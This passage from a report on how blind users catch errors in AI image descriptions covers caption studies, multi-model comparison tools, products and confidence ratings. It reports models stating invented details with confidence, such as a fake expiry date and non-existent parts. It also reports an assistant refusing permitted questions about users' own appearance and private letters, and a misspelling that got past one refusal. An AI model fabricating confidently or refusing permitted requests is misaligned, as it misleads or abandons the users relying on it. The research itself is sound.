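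Neither change affected people's overall trust in the captions, which averaged 3.9 out of 5. Four captions clashed with their tweets, and all four were at least partly wrong. For these, the cautious wording slightly lowered trust, from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale, and ratings of how well the captions explained the image, from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5. Numbers and words worked equally well.

For the four captions that fitted their tweets, the cautious wording raised the explanation rating slightly, from 3.8 to 4.0. MacLeod and colleagues welcome this, because they wanted people to rely more on captions that made sense. But two of the four were also wrong. A "bear" swimming in a national park was two otters, and the "broccoli" in a supermarket's tweet was pasta with green pesto and basil. The wording seems to have made people more sceptical of captions that didn't fit the tweet, but not of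 wrong captions that did.

The accuracy of the warnings also depended on the software's own estimate. The software gave a 98% chance that a picture of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse, so the cautious version warned of only a 2% chance of error. The experiment measured trust and usefulness, so it can't show how many more errors people would have caught with the warnings.

### Long answers from multimodal models

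Multimodal models' answers are more detailed than those captions. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), Huh, Xu and colleagues studied how believable such answers sound. They took photos and questions that blind people had sent to VizWiz and collected answers from GPT-4V, Gemini 1.0 and sighted people experienced in describing images. Twenty blind or low-vision evaluators and 20 sighted ones then ranked and rated a sample of the answers.

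On average, blind evaluators rated the likelihood that an answer was correct at 0.84 out of 1, and they rated all three sources highly. Sighted evaluators who could see the photos rated Gemini's answers significantly less correct than those from GPT-4V or the human describers. Huh and colleagues also report that blind evaluators tended to find wrong answers more plausible than sighted evaluators did. This is partly because some sighted evaluators could see the photo. But the researchers were comparing blind evaluators with sighted people who judged without it, so the missing photo may not fully explain the difference.

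In an automatic comparison with VizWiz's official answers to all 600 questions, GPT-4V scored 0.68 and Gemini 0.46, which suggests how much they differed in accuracy. These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.84, because the evaluators saw only a sample and VizWiz's official answers have faults. Still, Gemini's much lower accuracy doesn't seem to have made its answers sound much less believable.

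In interviews, blind evaluators said that answers seemed more correct when they were detailed and less correct when they expressed doubt. GPT-4V and the human describers often mentioned that a photo was blurred. Gemini rarely did, and evaluators trusted its answers even though they were short. When someone asked for the expiry date on a package of non-dairy cheese, GPT-4V responded that the photo was too blurry to read and the human describer said the date wasn't visible, but Gemini answered "06 05 2023".

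Listeners can reasonably trust an answer less when it mentions a blurred photo, but they may wrongly conclude that a photo was clear when they hear no such warning. GPT-4V indicated that it couldn't fully answer 82% of the questions that VizWiz classed as unanswerable, while Gemini did so for only 14%. Both models are now old, and the study measured how plausible answers seemed, not the share of errors that each evaluator caught.

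### Newer models

Later papers still rely on the 2024 experiment. In November 2025, Garg and colleagues cited its finding that users identified only half of the errors, and *Beyond Being Accurate* (October 2026) describes AI errors as difficult to detect without sight. Chen and colleagues studied whether presenting several descriptions together helps users find errors, which is a different task from judging a single answer.

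Users should miss fewer errors as models improve, even if they don't catch a larger share of them. In Hong and Kacorri's test, 12% of all answers were errors that the participant accepted. If an app were right 95% of the time and users still caught half of its mistakes, that figure would fall to 2.5%. But the share they catch might also fall, for example if the remaining errors were more plausible or if users checked less because they rarely heard a mistake.

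*StreetReaderAI* (2025) provides the closest recent measurement. It studied a tool that lets blind people explore Google's street-level photos by asking Gemini about them. Eleven blind or low-vision participants investigated a bus stop, a playground and a restaurant in unfamiliar places, then each answered 20 questions about what was there. Of the 220 answers, nine were wrong and four partly wrong, and all 13 mistakes came from the AI.

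Those 13 answers reflect AI errors that participants had accepted, but the researchers don't report how many other errors participants caught, so the result gives no catch rate. It does show which errors were hard to notice. Of the 32 wrong answers Gemini gave to participants' own questions, 20 wrongly indicated that something was absent, such as a bike rack outside the restaurant. A person exploring from a laptop can't check for the rack by touch.

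Participants gave the tool's accuracy at those three places a median rating of 6 out of 7. The rating was largely deserved, since Gemini answered 86% of 816 questions correctly and got only 4% completely wrong. But participants couldn't know that, and one said, "I don't have vision so I don't really know." They judged accuracy better when they had other information. One participant immediately recognized that the tool had taken him to the wrong branch of a restaurant chain. Earlier, he had heard Gemini answer that a different restaurant was not nearby, but the tool's list of places, drawn from map data, included it.

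Touch can also reveal AI errors, but it can take time. In the product-manual study by Padma Reddy and colleagues, blind people usually noticed when AI-written instructions moved to the wrong step, and fixed this by asking again. Invented parts wasted more of their time. Participants searched for an AM/PM slider that didn't exist and listened for a click that never came. A user who can't find a part by touch may have missed it, so a failed search doesn't show whether the part exists.

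In *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026) observed what happens when an AI contradicts something the user already believes. Fourteen blind or low-vision people explored maps with a laptop's trackpad and asked an assistant running Gemini 2.5 questions. In a test before the study, the assistant's answers matched the reference answers for 83% of questions.

Five participants heard an answer that conflicted with what they had felt or remembered. Four kept their own view, and the fifth doubted their own memory. One of the four had visited a shop that the assistant said existed only online. Another had eaten at a restaurant and rejected the assistant's answer about it because "Bechamel is not vegan". But a third participant misunderstood a correct direction and trusted her memory of the route instead, so not everyone who kept their own view had caught an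 error.

Three others said they had seen no mistakes, and another hadn't considered whether to trust the assistant. Catching an error didn't necessarily make people more cautious. The participant who knew the shop existed compared the mistake to an ordinary glitch in Google Maps and kept trusting the assistant.

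## Does lining up several models' answers help users find errors?

Comparing several models' answers helps users find more errors, but no study has measured what share of the errors they find. The main evidence is a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues. Blind participants who had nine AI descriptions of a picture instead of one pointed out four to five times as many unreliable claims, and most of their factual objections were right.

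Few people would collect nine descriptions by hand, so Chen and colleagues built a tool that collects them and arranges them for a screen reader.

### How the tool combines nine descriptions

The user supplies a picture and a question. The tool sends both to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each, and combines the nine answers as follows:

1. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits each description into small claims, such as "the shirt is red".
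2. It groups claims about the same thing. "A red shirt" and "a crimson top" count as the same claim, while "red" and "orange" count as a conflict.
3. It writes a sentence for each group, joins conflicting claims with "or", and notes how many descriptions support each one.
4. It arranges the sentences into paragraphs, from the general to the detailed, and keeps claims that appeared in only one description.
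5. The tool then turns this merged description into a short summary under three headings: agreements, disagreements and unique mentions.

In one example, the merged description of a living room includes "a white coffee table with a marble or glass or wood top". All three GPT descriptions and two of Gemini's had marble, all three of Claude's had glass, and one of Gemini's had wood. The user can hear this information as counts, percentages (56% for marble, 33% for glass and 11% for wood) or phrases such as "poorly supported", or can turn it off.

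GPT described the table as marble every time, so a user who asked it three times would have heard no disagreement. Only a second model's descriptions showed that the material was in doubt. The 56% is the share of descriptions that mentioned marble, not the chance that the table is marble. Three of the five descriptions that mentioned marble came from GPT.

Turning off the support information can hide which details are uncertain. The same example mentions "books and a television" on a shelf, although only GPT mentioned the books and only Gemini the television. Without the counts, both sound as certain as the white table, which appeared in all nine descriptions. The support phrases are also inconsistent, since the example calls the books "moderately supported" and the glass "poorly supported", though each appeared in three of the nine descriptions.

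### Fifteen people and nine difficult pictures

All 15 participants had used AI image descriptions before. Nine were totally blind and six could perceive some light. Over a video call, they worked through nine pictures that the researchers expected the models to describe differently.

Three of the pictures were hard for models to interpret: a map showing how many Americans have ancestors from each European country, a bar chart of references to alcohol in Taylor Swift's lyrics, and a washing machine's control panel. Another three were poor-quality photos of a computer screen, some medication and a baseball card. The other three raised questions of opinion, such as whether a shirt and trousers matched.

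Each participant used three formats: a single description, a list of all nine, and the merged description with its summary. They used each format for three pictures, one of each kind. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable, whether a false claim, a guess that the picture couldn't confirm, or an opinion. The researchers then checked the factual objections against the pictures.

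| Result | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Factual objections that were right | 18 of 23 (78%) | 69 of 86 (80%) | 91 of 104 (88%) |
| Right factual objections per picture | 0.40 | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| False alarms per picture | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Average reliability rating, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

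The first row includes opinions and a few irrelevant remarks, which the next three rows leave out.

Participants rarely objected to anything in a single description. The 15 of them heard 45 single descriptions and correctly identified seven false claims, plus 11 guesses. They identified 42 false claims with the list and 63 with the merged description and summary. For the map, the chart and the washing machine, the number rose from four with a single description to 29 with the merged version.

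Most of the gain came from having several descriptions, whether listed or merged. The merged summary led to only slightly more flags than the list, a difference that could be due to chance. But participants found the summary much easier to use, and 13 of the 15 said the list contained too much information to process. "List is way too much because you have to remember all of them," one said. Eleven ranked the summary as their favourite. Two preferred the list because they could look for differences themselves.

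The summary could also show people which part of a description needed attention. One participant learned from it that the models agreed on which Taylor Swift album had the most references to alcohol, but disagreed about the references themselves. She then examined these more carefully.

Participants disagreed about how the tool should show support for a claim. Five preferred the names of the models, four preferred percentages and two preferred phrases. The other four wanted no such information, because the text sounded more natural without it.

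The lower reliability ratings are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues wanted users to trust accurate descriptions more than inaccurate ones, but did not compare the ratings with the number of errors in each description. Participants may have become better at judging which descriptions to trust, or they may have become more suspicious of all of them. People who have just read nine conflicting descriptions could reasonably give the set a low rating even if one description was entirely right.

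### What gives a single description away?

Participants who heard one description had to judge it by its wording and by what they already knew. They gave missing detail as the reason for 13 of their 24 flags, and tentative wording for five. Another four flags came from experience with AI models, such as knowing that the models often get numbers wrong.

Missing detail is a useful warning when the user needs that detail. One participant complained that a description of the medication left out the dose and ingredients, which were "actually what I want". But another said he would avoid a "sketchy" description and choose a more thorough one. That rule would favour a model that invents details to fill gaps.

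Tentative wording can draw attention to the wrong claim. One description said that an object "appears to be" a baseball card, then stated that it was from the Philadelphia Phillies. A participant asked why the description was so unsure about the card. The object was a baseball card, but according to the study's caption it showed a San Diego Padres player, so the error was in the team, which the description had stated without hedging. Tone also misled the participant who trusted the error-filled Taylor Swift chart description because it "sounded more factual."

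*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how tentative wording affects people's judgement, though not specifically among blind people. When the researchers added tentative wording to all the wrong answers and only those, participants accepted 34% of them, compared with 59% without it. In another condition, they added it based on the model's own uncertainty, so some wrong answers didn't get it. Participants accepted 62% of those, compared with 56% when no answers had tentative wording. The increase is small, but it fits the idea that people may take plain wording as a sign of accuracy once they have heard the AI express doubt elsewhere.

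One participant in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study trusted the text that Be My AI read from packages, assuming that "the app would not invent information". Another was more cautious about colours and would ask "a couple of times to make sure". Asking again would not have flagged GPT's answer about the marble table, because GPT gave the same answer all three times.

### From wording to differences

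When participants had several descriptions, they relied almost entirely on inconsistency. It was the reason for 97 of the 101 flags with the list and 112 of the 118 with the merged version. They largely stopped citing vague or tentative wording, although the descriptions still contained it.

Participants took some differences more seriously than others. One was willing to ignore trivial differences between the numbers on the ancestry map, but thought the figure for the United Kingdom "jumps too much". Another distrusted a set of claims because none of them had strong support.

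Participants had more trouble with claims that only one model made. One participant flagged a correct claim about Romania on the ancestry map because only some models had mentioned the country. The map contained far more numbers than any one description could include, so the descriptions covered different ones. Another participant heard about a chart's axes in only one description and said, "It is what I need, but I'm not sure if it is correct."

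A detail that appears in only one model's answer can also be the most useful part of the comparison. One participant, who often posts photos on social media, learned from just one of the answers that the dragonfly in a picture was out of focus. He thought he would probably have missed this if he had used only ChatGPT.

Differences between answers can also show users what to check by other means, such as touch. When two models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or rounded, the same participant said he could tell if he were holding it. He added that he would then be biased against the model that had got the shape wrong. That would be sensible, although a model that gets a bottle's shape wrong may still read its label correctly.

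Users who rely on inconsistencies to find errors can miss the errors that models share, yet one participant said the agreements section made her feel "pretty secure". In Garg and colleagues' product test, all four models misidentified a Sprite Zero. Merged in the same way, their answers would become "Pepsi (75%) or Dr Pepper (25%)". A user would know that the brand was in doubt, but might reasonably assume that it was one of the two.

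*I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It* (Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar risk among 12 blind screen-reader users who checked AI output while working on spreadsheets. Agreement between chats or between models sometimes gave participants false confidence.

The risk matters because people want to use such comparisons for important questions. Chen and colleagues let participants try the tool on their own pictures and classed 14 of the 18 as high-stakes. Participants asked about the correct dose of a medicine, the path of a tornado and whether a wound on a finger was healing.

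### Is "4.9 times" a fair measure?

Chen and colleagues report that users identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the merged version as with a single description. This ratio counts every flag users raised, 118 compared with 24. It changes little when opinions, irrelevant remarks and false alarms are left out, because users made 91 correct factual objections with the merged version and 18 with a single description, or about five times as many.

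But nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and so probably more errors to find. Suppose, for example, that the single description contained two unreliable claims and the nine descriptions contained ten different ones between them. Participants averaged 0.40 correct objections per picture with one description and 2.02 with nine, so they would have found about 20% of the unreliable claims in both cases. If the nine descriptions contained only four different unreliable claims, participants would have found about half of them. Without a count of all the errors, we can't tell which example is closer to the truth.

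Some of the extra errors would also come from descriptions that a user with one app would never have heard. Catching Claude's mistake is little direct help to someone who was only going to ask GPT-4o. A fairer test would give users one fixed description, with or without the other eight, and count how many of its errors they rejected. In Hong and Kacorri's experiment, which found a 49% catch rate, the researchers knew whether every answer was right, so the two studies' results can't be compared.

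The instructions probably raised the number of flags too. Participants had to look for unreliable claims, and the summary listed many candidates under "disagreements". Someone who just wants to do the laundry may not spend four minutes studying every difference between descriptions of a washing machine. Everyday pictures would also be less favourable to the tool. Participants found the comparison less useful when the descriptions were similar, as they probably would be for a clear photo of a common object.

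The tool also had little to compare in pictures of people. GPT-4o refused to describe them, while Claude and Gemini gave vague details such as "well-defined eyebrows".

Using a model to combine the descriptions can introduce new errors. The model can treat two different claims as the same, omit a detail, or miscount how many descriptions support it. A sample summary in the paper lists a room's "traditional" atmosphere among the agreements, then lists "traditional or vintage" as unique to Claude's description. This mistake is harmless, but a similar one about a medicine could make it look as if the descriptions agree on a doubtful dose.

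The summary can also hide small differences, because its instructions require the model to choose one common wording for each agreement, such as "the shirt is blue" instead of "blue, possibly cyan". The user can check the original descriptions, but that means going through the long list that most participants wanted to avoid.

Newer models have replaced the three that Chen and colleagues compared, and no later study appears to have repeated the experiment with the newer ones. These probably make fewer errors, but comparing their answers may expose a smaller share of their errors, because accurate models tend to make the same mistakes.

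### Products that offer several models

JAWS, a screen reader for Windows, can show image descriptions from two AI services. By default it gives one short description, according to *Picture Smart AI*, a help page from JAWS's maker, Freedom Scientific. Users can select "Get more details", or add Shift to the command, to get longer descriptions from both ChatGPT and Claude. The company reports that users value having two services mainly because it helps them spot hallucinations.

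JAWS users have to find the differences between the descriptions themselves. Jones (2024), in *Picture Smart Challenges*, says that big differences mean one or both descriptions are wrong, and suggests running Picture Smart again if something seems doubtful. Jones also warns against relying on Picture Smart alone for medical information.

A sample on the help page shows how much judgement this can take. The short description of a group of friends on a beach mentions people singing and someone playing a guitar. The long description of the same photo covers the friends' clothes, gestures and positions, but mentions neither singing nor a guitar. Such a detailed description would probably mention a guitar, so the guitar may be invented, but a reader can't tell from the two texts.

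After the user has opened both descriptions in Picture Smart AI, the link for follow-up questions leads only to ChatGPT, so the user gets no second opinion when asking about a specific detail. In the VisionPal diary study, most of the errors occurred in follow-up answers. Freedom Scientific's June 2026 training session, *Use AI Features in JAWS, ZoomText, and Fusion*, still included Picture Smart AI.

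PiccyBot, a phone app that describes photos and videos, has an option called PiccyBot Mix that collects descriptions from OpenAI, Google and Mistral models and keeps only what all three have in common. The app's developer, Martijn van der Spek (2024), explained the option in August 2025 in *New AI app for describing images and video*, a forum thread he had started. He expected it to "all but avoid any hallucination" and recommended it to users who wanted the most accurate description. It works only for still images.

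Keeping only the details that all three models mention should remove many that only one model has invented, but it can't remove a mistake that all three make. It can also remove true details. If two models mention a sticker that warns against alcohol and the third doesn't, the user won't hear about it. Chen and colleagues' tool would have listed the sticker with its level of support, but the text would have been longer.

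Leaving out a disputed detail is safer when the user expects to hear it. If the models disagree about whether a tablet is 100 mg or 200 mg and the description gives no dose, a user who expected one will know to look elsewhere.

In *Layers of image description*, a post on the same forum, Charli-Jo (2026) suggests involving a person for medicine labels and food safety, using PiccyBot Mix when accuracy matters but the decision isn't critical, and using ordinary apps for everything else. This is a sensible use of model comparison, since it catches only some errors.

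PiccyBot's paid version also lets users choose individual models and compare them by hand. In March 2026, one user in van der Spek's thread liked having so many options but didn't "have a clue which one I am supposed to be using". As of June 2026, Sparkling Apps told users on the app's store page, *PiccyBot*, to "always verify critical information with a sighted person".

Another user in the thread said that, as he understood it, PiccyBot's main screen sends each question with the picture but without the earlier questions, while its "Ask more" screen sends the whole conversation. He preferred "Ask more" because its answers were more useful. But the main screen may be better for a second reading of a doubtful number, because it doesn't send the model its previous answer.

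A public website offers the same kind of comparison as Chen and colleagues' tool, including the summary of agreements, disagreements and unique mentions. According to its *Getting Started* page, anyone can browse nine finished examples. To try their own pictures, users must enter API keys for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which are codes that give software access to each company's models. This is a lot of setup for someone who wants to check a food label. Users of NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, can also set up more than one model through an add-on. In the forum thread *NVDA AI Contents Describer Addon*, one user described adding keys for both ChatGPT and Gemini in June 2025.

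## What else could the tools do to make errors easier to catch?

A single app could do more to help its users find errors, even without a second model's answer. Most apps don't indicate how reliable each answer is. When Alharbi and colleagues published their study in 2024, commercial visual assistance apps did not offer confidence ratings. A later review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* found that major commercial systems still lacked reliability cues for individual answers, according to *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a news report from December 5. These systems also lacked alerts that interrupt to warn the user of a hazard.

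### Would a confidence rating help?

A confidence rating is a number or phrase that shows how likely an answer is to be right. Ratings are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of answers rated "90%" are right.

Suppose an app answers 100 questions and gives 60 of its answers a 90% chance of being right and the other 40 a 50% chance. If these ratings are well calibrated, about 54 answers in the first group and 20 in the second are right. A user who thoroughly checked only the 40 doubtful answers would catch about 20 of the 26 errors. But if the app were overconfident and only 42 of the 60 highly rated answers were right, the same user would miss 18 errors instead of six.

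Good calibration isn't enough to help the user decide which answers to check. In the first case, the app could have rated all 100 answers at 74%. That would match its overall accuracy, but every answer would seem equally likely to be wrong.

The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether they wanted ratings. One thought ratings would save time when reading documents. If an app rated its reading of a page at 80% or 90%, this person would know the text recognition had gone badly and would find someone to read the page aloud. That is sensible even though those ratings sound high, because a page with 90% of its words right has one word in ten wrong.

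Another participant preferred words such as "uncertain" or "possible", and wanted the tool to mark the doubtful text. Marking it is especially important on a medicine label, where a high rating for the whole label could hide one doubtful digit in the dose.

Others saw no use for ratings. "Either it's working or it's not working," one said, adding that they had too much going on to need more information. Another brought up AI's repeated mistakes about people of different races and wanted developers to fix such errors instead of explaining them.

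A rating also makes a spoken answer longer. An app could mention only low ratings, but users might then assume that an answer without a rating was right, much as listeners trusted Gemini's answers when it didn't mention blur.

### Can a model grade its own answers?

One participant thought confidence ratings were impossible. They argued that the AI "is relying on its own measurements", so without the original document to compare with, "there's really no way to calculate those statistics".

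This is partly right, since a model that has misread a label can't compare its answer with the correct text. But developers can test the ratings first on photos whose right answers they know. If only 70% of the answers rated 90% are right, they can adjust the scale. The ratings also have to be generally lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and recent research suggests that they can be.

Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested three ways of estimating uncertainty on 12 openly available models:

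- **Asking the model.** It can give a percentage with its answer, reply "UNKNOWN", or judge whether its finished answer is true.
- **Examining its word choices.** A model calculates a probability for each possible next word fragment. If several fragments have similar probabilities, the model is less certain than if one is far ahead.
- **Asking repeatedly.** The model answers the same question up to ten times, and another program compares the meanings. Widely differing answers suggest uncertainty.

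The researchers measured how well each method separated wrong answers from right ones. A random guess between one of each would identify the wrong answer 50% of the time. Asking the model for a percentage was only slightly better, at 60%. Asking it to judge its finished answer reached 71%, and the best method based on repeated answers reached 74%. Larger models were better at judging their own answers.

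Repeating a question can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. When a model answered the same multiple-choice question ten times, its answers had only about two different meanings on average.

These signals are still too weak to rely on. The models answered 61% of the questions correctly. To keep errors down to one in five of the answers shown, the best single method had to withhold 54% of answers, and the published figures imply that up to 24 of every 54 withheld answers were right. Seifi and colleagues conclude that no method is ready for safe deployment.

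Their tests also used standard collections of images and questions, not blind people's own photos. Some of the methods need the model's internal probabilities, which app developers may not be able to get from closed models. Developers can still ask the model how certain it is or repeat the question, but generating ten extra answers costs money and takes time.

A single confidence rating can also combine doubt about what is in the image with doubt about the model's reasoning. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a way to train models to give a separate rating for each. The two ratings often differed. When a model's visual confidence was between 80% and 90%, its confidence in its reasoning ranged from 10% to 100%. The visual rating was also substantially lower for answers based on visual mistakes.

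This distinction would help a blind user decide what to do next. If the model may have misread a label, the user can take another photo. If it has read "10/01" clearly but the date could mean 10 January or October 1, a sharper photo won't help, and the user needs to ask whoever wrote the document.

### When should an app decline to answer?

An app can also decline to answer when it is too uncertain. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues tested models' ability to do this in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, the Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt study that included pictures with too little information for a reliable answer. Anders Søgaard told Hildebrandt that, for an assistive tool, knowing when not to answer is at least as important as answering.

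Letting a model reply "UNKNOWN" seems to work best when the user asks for one fact. In tests by Seifi and colleagues, these replies were a fairly useful signal for questions that needed one-sentence answers, but barely better than chance for long answers. The researchers suggest that one "UNKNOWN" can't express doubt about a single detail among many. A user worried about a dose may therefore get a reply that better reflects the model's uncertainty by asking only for the dose, rather than for a description of the bottle.

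In the diary study, VisionPal inconsistently refused questions about people as well as about private letters. It refused one participant several times when they asked about gender or eye colour, but described two others' own appearance without trouble. Another participant avoided a refusal by accidentally misspelling "describe" as "discord".

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that such refusals can keep blind people from information they would struggle to get privately any other way. Someone whose app won't read a letter about their salary may have to show it to a neighbour, which is less private than using the app. The case for refusing is stronger when a user asks about a stranger in a photo, though an app can't always tell whose face or letter is in the picture.

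When an app declines to answer, it should give the reason. A user who hears "The strength is out of view" can turn the bottle, and one who hears "I can't read personal names" knows to stop taking photos and find another reader. One diary participant wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats" instead of refusals. Such estimates would suit a question about eye colour better than one about a dose, where a user might act on the guess and forget the caveat.

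### Camera guidance that a blind user can follow

Better photos prevent many errors, but older apps' guidance for taking them was hard to follow. Seeing AI's Document mode announced which edges of a page were in view. A participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study who heard "top left corner" had to work out that the camera was pointing too far left, then move it right. The app didn't tell them which way to move or how far.

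Another participant compared it to a game. They would hear "left edge visible", move down, and hear that the left edge was no longer visible. After they moved again, the app would report that the right edge had disappeared. "To what degree do I go down?" they asked.

Participants wanted the app to tell them where to move the camera instead of where it was. For bottles, one suggested that the app detect words cut off at the edge and tell the user to "rotate right". Alharbi and colleagues propose adding distances, or how far to turn a round object. In the diary study, participants also wanted to know when it was easier to move the object than the phone, for example when a receipt was upside down.

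Google's newer Guided Vision setting comes closer to this, although a user told to "pan right", for example, still doesn't know how far to go. An app also needs information about what the user is looking for. A centred photo of the front of a packet doesn't help someone who wants the cooking instructions on the back. One diary participant therefore wanted the app to ask what to focus on first, then keep giving directions until the target was centred.

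Guidance can also help users work out why an answer is wrong. Alharbi and colleagues cite a study by Hong and colleagues in which blind people trained an object recognizer with their own photos. Hearing that a photo was blurred, for example, helped them improve the recognizer. If an app reports that a label is sharp and fully in view but still gives a strange answer, the user has more reason to suspect the model than the photo.

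### Exploring a picture by touch

A spoken description presents a picture in an order set by the AI. Touch exploration lets the user move a finger across the picture on a phone screen and hear what is at each point. *Image Explorer* (Lee, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with several layers, so that a user can find an object and then get more detail about it.

Exploring a photo's layout lets the user check the caption for contradictions, which a longer caption from the same model might not allow. For example, someone exploring the photo of Hillary Clinton that came with a caption about a skateboarder might find a person, a stage and a crowd, but no skateboard.

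In 2022, the team compared ImageExplorer with the picture-exploration features of Facebook and Seeing AI in a study of 12 blind people. Exploring generally made participants more sceptical of imperfect captions, which is encouraging, but greater scepticism can also lead people to doubt correct ones. The labels under the user's finger also come from AI, so if it has mistaken a white cane for a hiking pole, touching the cane will bring up the label "hiking pole".

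Touch exploration also takes time and concentration. After ImageExplorer came out on Apple's App Store, 371 people used it over 12 months to explore pictures 694 times, or fewer than twice each on average. Researchers have since built tools that reduce the effort by guiding users through a picture. Touch exploration seems better suited to a family photo or a picture someone plans to post than to a quick check of a tin, which the user can pick up.

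### What happens when a user corrects the AI?

Be My AI's apology for getting a phone extension wrong didn't mean that the model had learned from the correction.

A company trains a model before releasing it, and a conversation doesn't normally change what the model learned. A correction can affect later answers in the same chat if the app sends the earlier messages along with each new one, as VisionPal did, but the next chat starts without it. Some chatbots can save notes about a user between chats. These notes are also added to the input and don't change the model.

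A user's correction changes the model only if the developer collects it, decides whether it is right, and uses it in later training. Until then, other users can keep getting the same error. A correction may not even work within the chat. Be My AI, for example, kept calling a white cane a "hiking pole" after being corrected. Many models are weak at recognizing assistive devices, so fixing this error probably requires better training data.

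Apps could make it easier to report errors to the people who can fix them. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study suggested a short "how did we do?" prompt that users could skip. Another said they used Seeing AI so often that a prompt after every scan "would drive me crazy". A third pointed out that feedback forms also have to work for blind people who can't type and who communicate through other aids.

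Reporting errors also takes work. One participant described finding the feedback form, getting out a Bluetooth keyboard and worrying that dictation would get something wrong. They would rather take part in a paid interview or survey. Alharbi and colleagues propose audits in which companies pay disabled people to find errors, then report what changes the companies made.

However, a company that relied on such reports would hear about obvious errors, such as the boots identified as food, more often than believable ones, such as a wrong dose. To find the errors users miss, it also needs people to check a sample of answers against the original photos, with the users' consent.

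### Nine behaviours for a visual assistant

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues combine several of these ideas in what they call the "visual assistant" skill. They based its nine behaviours on their diary study and earlier research, and give examples such as these:

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral, factual communication | Calling a pizza "pepperoni", not "delicious" |
| Adaptive communication | Asking whether the user generally prefers short or long descriptions |
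| Goal-oriented collaboration | Asking what the user wants to do in a kitchen before describing it |
| Guidance on photo quality | Asking the user to turn a can slowly until a sound plays |
| Comprehensive information | Saying that a cake appears to be chocolate, but that the user should check the label for nuts |
| Awareness of the user's situation | Letting the user speak instead of pressing a button while eating |
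| Privacy protection | Pointing out that an address is in view and suggesting how to move the camera |
| Openness about uncertainty | Giving "moderate" confidence that fruit is ripe, and suggesting that the user feel and smell it |
| Graceful hand-off | Sending the user to a specialist or the maker's manual when the assistant lacks the information |

The suggestion to feel and smell the fruit is especially useful because it gives the user evidence that doesn't come from the AI. A graceful hand-off could have helped the diary participant who asked VisionPal how to change a printer's black ink cartridge. VisionPal gave detailed but inaccurate instructions and wrongly described built-in braille markings.

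Some of the behaviours conflict. To give comprehensive information, a tool has to offer more best guesses, which gives the user more claims to check. Warnings about uncertainty and privacy also make answers longer, and participants disliked sitting through information they hadn't asked for.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that model developers train for these behaviours, app makers put them in the model's standing instructions, and users adjust them through settings. They have not tested whether the behaviours help people catch more errors. Standing instructions would be the easiest place to start, because VisionPal's asked only for a brief, useful description. But instructions can't make a model notice every mistake, so Be My AI, which is instructed to suggest a volunteer when it is unsure, won't always do so when it is wrong.

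### Who should do the checking?

Alharbi and colleagues use the idea of "misfitting", from the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, to explain why so much of this work falls to users. Garland-Thomson's example is a wheelchair user, who fits in a building with a lift but misfits in one with only stairs. The problem comes from the mismatch between the person and the building, not from the person alone.

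Developers have trained computer vision largely on sighted people's photos, and it is less accurate on photos blind people take. Blind users partly compensate by shaking cans, dialling numbers and remembering which shirts they own. Alharbi and colleagues regard this as expertise that designers should learn from, but they also question whether blind people should have to do this work, or want to.

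Some people have to do much more checking than others. One participant tried to read Korean text with Seeing AI and Envision and "couldn't read for nothing". Another said that few apps paid attention to Khmer, their native language. A user whose mail and groceries are mostly in English, from large American brands, will probably encounter fewer errors than either of them.

Developers are in a better position than users to find the errors that affect everyone. Before releasing a new model, a company can test it on thousands of photos taken by blind people and publish the error rates for doses, dates and colours. Without such tests, users have to discover the same weaknesses themselves, often after an error has caused trouble. Developers also need blind people's help to choose what to test. Alharbi and colleagues cite a review by Gamage and colleagues, which found that 82% of studies of smart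 assistive devices had not involved blind people. Researchers had also neglected tasks that blind people wanted help with, such as filling in paper forms.

But developers can't do all the checking, because they don't know what is in a user's cupboard or what the doctor prescribed. They also shouldn't make all the decisions. One participant said of filling in a form with a sighted reader, "I'm not going to just let that person take over," and wanted the same back-and-forth with an AI.

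That is a good reason to let users decide what an app does with a doubtful answer. Someone looking for keywords for a web search may want the app's best guess, while someone checking a dose may want a number only if the label is clear. The app can't always detect which task the user is doing. It could withhold doubtful doses by default, explain why, and let the user ask for the partial reading, which might help a pharmacist on the phone identify the bottle.
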